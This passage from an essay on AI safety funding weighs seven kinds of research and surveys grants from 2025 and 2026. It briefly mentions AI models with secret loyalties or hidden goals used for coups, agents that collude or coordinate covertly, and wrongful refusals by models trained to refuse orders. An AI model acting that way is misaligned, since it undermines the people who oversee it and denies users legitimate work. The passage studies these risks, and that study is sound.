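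Pressing Casper's button would also stop research that regulators may need. An inspector who has to check a system more capable than any person will need some form of scalable oversight. Casper supports a pause in AI development, during which people could manage without such methods for a while. Without a pause, companies would keep building more capable AI after the research on supervising it had stopped.

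### Comparing seven kinds of work

Nobody has measured most of the effects in this table, so the entries are judgements.

| Kind of work | Likely direct effect | Likely induced effect | Would companies pay anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for obedience | Fewer accidents, but a more useful tool for a bad owner | Earlier release and more delegation | Mostly yes, because it improves the product |
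| Evaluations that reveal danger | None until somebody acts on the results | More caution after a bad result, but possibly less after a good one | Partly, if they control what becomes public |
| Interpretability | Easier to find hidden faults | Faster development, but also more workable regulation | Increasingly |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Harder to stage a coup with AI, and easier to find other hidden goals | Armies may buy AI more readily after a clean audit | Little, because executives are among the suspects |
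| Training to refuse illegitimate orders | Harder to seize power, but some wrongful refusals | Some governments switch to more obedient models, while others delegate more | Some will, but it can cost them contracts |
| Safety among many agents | Less cheating, conflict and collusion | Larger groups of agents in use sooner | For their own agents, but less for harm between companies |
| Tools for verifying agreements | None on any single system | Easier for rivals to slow down together | Little, unless an agreement is close |

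The case for public funding is weakest for research on training AI systems to obey, because companies need it to sell their products and it has the clearest side effects. Research on rare or hidden failures is the main exception, since customers won't demand it and the failures could be catastrophic.

Evaluations look better on Trammell's criterion because they give a developer a new reason to take risks only when the results are reassuring. Companies pay for some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects that an industry-backed fund supports, including one that tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. An outside funder probably adds the most by paying evaluators who can publish a bad result without the company's permission.

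Audits for secret loyalties do well on nearly every criterion. They help auditors more than they help sales, and they could also uncover hidden goals that arose by accident, so even a funder who worries only about misalignment has reason to support them. But researchers have to build disloyal models to practise on, and a plotter could learn from their methods. Guest and colleagues might share such findings only with people who work on safeguards.

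Training models to refuse illegitimate orders is harder for a charity to support well, because a technical team has a weak claim to decide which orders are illegitimate. Grants could instead pay for legal work on rules for which orders a model should refuse, and for tests of whether models follow those rules.

Critch rated training many agents together only 2 out of 10. He expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and he feared that machines that cooperate well with each other might exclude people. But researchers can also study how groups of agents fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that aligning individual models is not enough when agents with different owners share digital systems. According to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one new fellow will study how agents coordinate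 covertly, and another will plant decoy agents to catch collusion. Such research addresses Critch's fear better than teaching agents to cooperate more efficiently.

Tools for verifying agreements have the most uncertain payoff. They could let two companies or countries trust each other enough to slow down, but they achieve almost nothing if neither wants an agreement. In that case the main loss is the money, whereas a misjudged grant for obedience research could make the world less safe.

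### The case for intent alignment

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Critch about priorities. He thought a disaster like the one in Critch's production web story needed failures of both coordination and intent alignment, so solving either problem would make it much less likely. His best guess was that, all else equal, intent alignment was the better choice for technical researchers at the margin.

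Shah agreed that companies had strong reasons to make AI do what people want. Even so, he put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at about 10% if nobody did extra work out of concern for the long-term future. He was also much more optimistic than Critch about how well governance would go by default. His judgement was about the value of additional work around 2021, and it could change as companies pay for more alignment research themselves.

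Christiano added that alignment research can reduce competitive pressure. If aligning a system costs little, a company gains little advantage over its competitors by skipping it, and more of the AI in use will be aligned. This is a good reason to fund methods that lower the cost of alignment, but companies are also most likely to adopt and pay for those methods.

Market incentives may still not produce enough safety work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that people will spend more on safety as they use AI for more critical work, but argues that the problem won't solve itself. It also argues that approaches that show no sign of working on current models are unlikely to work on future ones. That counts against some of the most neglected research in Critch's table, such as agent foundations.

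Shah thought that whether a researcher worked on alignment or coordination mattered less than which of the two they found more interesting. A specialist in training methods who moves into treaty verification may take years to become useful. Critch replied that he wanted more people to work on the neglected problems, but had never wanted everyone to leave alignment. Shah later said Critch had convinced him that settling which kind of work was better at the margin wasn't very important.

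A funder also has to consider the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that, if misalignment is the larger danger, spending a budget on obedience research removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, while spending it on verification tools removes 0.05. If structural risk is larger, obedience research adds 0.05 points and the tools remove 0.1. A funder who thinks there is a 30% chance that misalignment is the larger danger should expect both choices to reduce risk equally. At 40%, obedience research is the better choice, even though it will probably increase risk slightly.

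An audit method might remove 0.2 points in the first case and 0.08 in the second. If the first case has a 30% probability, the method's expected benefit is 0.116 points, compared with 0.085 for either of the others. This invented example illustrates why a funder who is unsure which case holds might prefer work that helps in both.

### What funders supported in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes trust as "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption" and says that solving alignment would remove it. The government therefore hopes that alignment research will lead to the faster roll-out that Critch fears.

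By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It supported 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The government had announced a second round for the summer, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

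AISI has spent much less on studying how AI affects the systems society depends on. It awarded about £4 million to 20 projects on subjects such as AI in healthcare and energy (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). That is roughly a seventh of the Alignment Project's total, but the comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the Alignment Project also funds research on transparency and human oversight.

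Work on groups of agents is attracting more money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other partners. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the grants website Granted. The largest awards the foundation lists include $500,000 for a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the foundations of cooperation. A more typical grant of $150,974 went to a project on helping agents adapt quickly and safely to new teams.

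Other funders are building capacity outside the companies, as Nielsen recommends. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, including by verifying agreements as neutral parties. Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, has committed $500 million over five years. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first $18.1 million, announced in May 2026, includes $3 million for a programme on AI and civic life.

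Research funding seems scarcer than applicants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, so fewer than 8% won a grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 PhD fellows from 240 applicants, or about 6%. Many rejected proposals may have been weak, but funders can probably expand work on groups of agents without asking alignment specialists to change fields.
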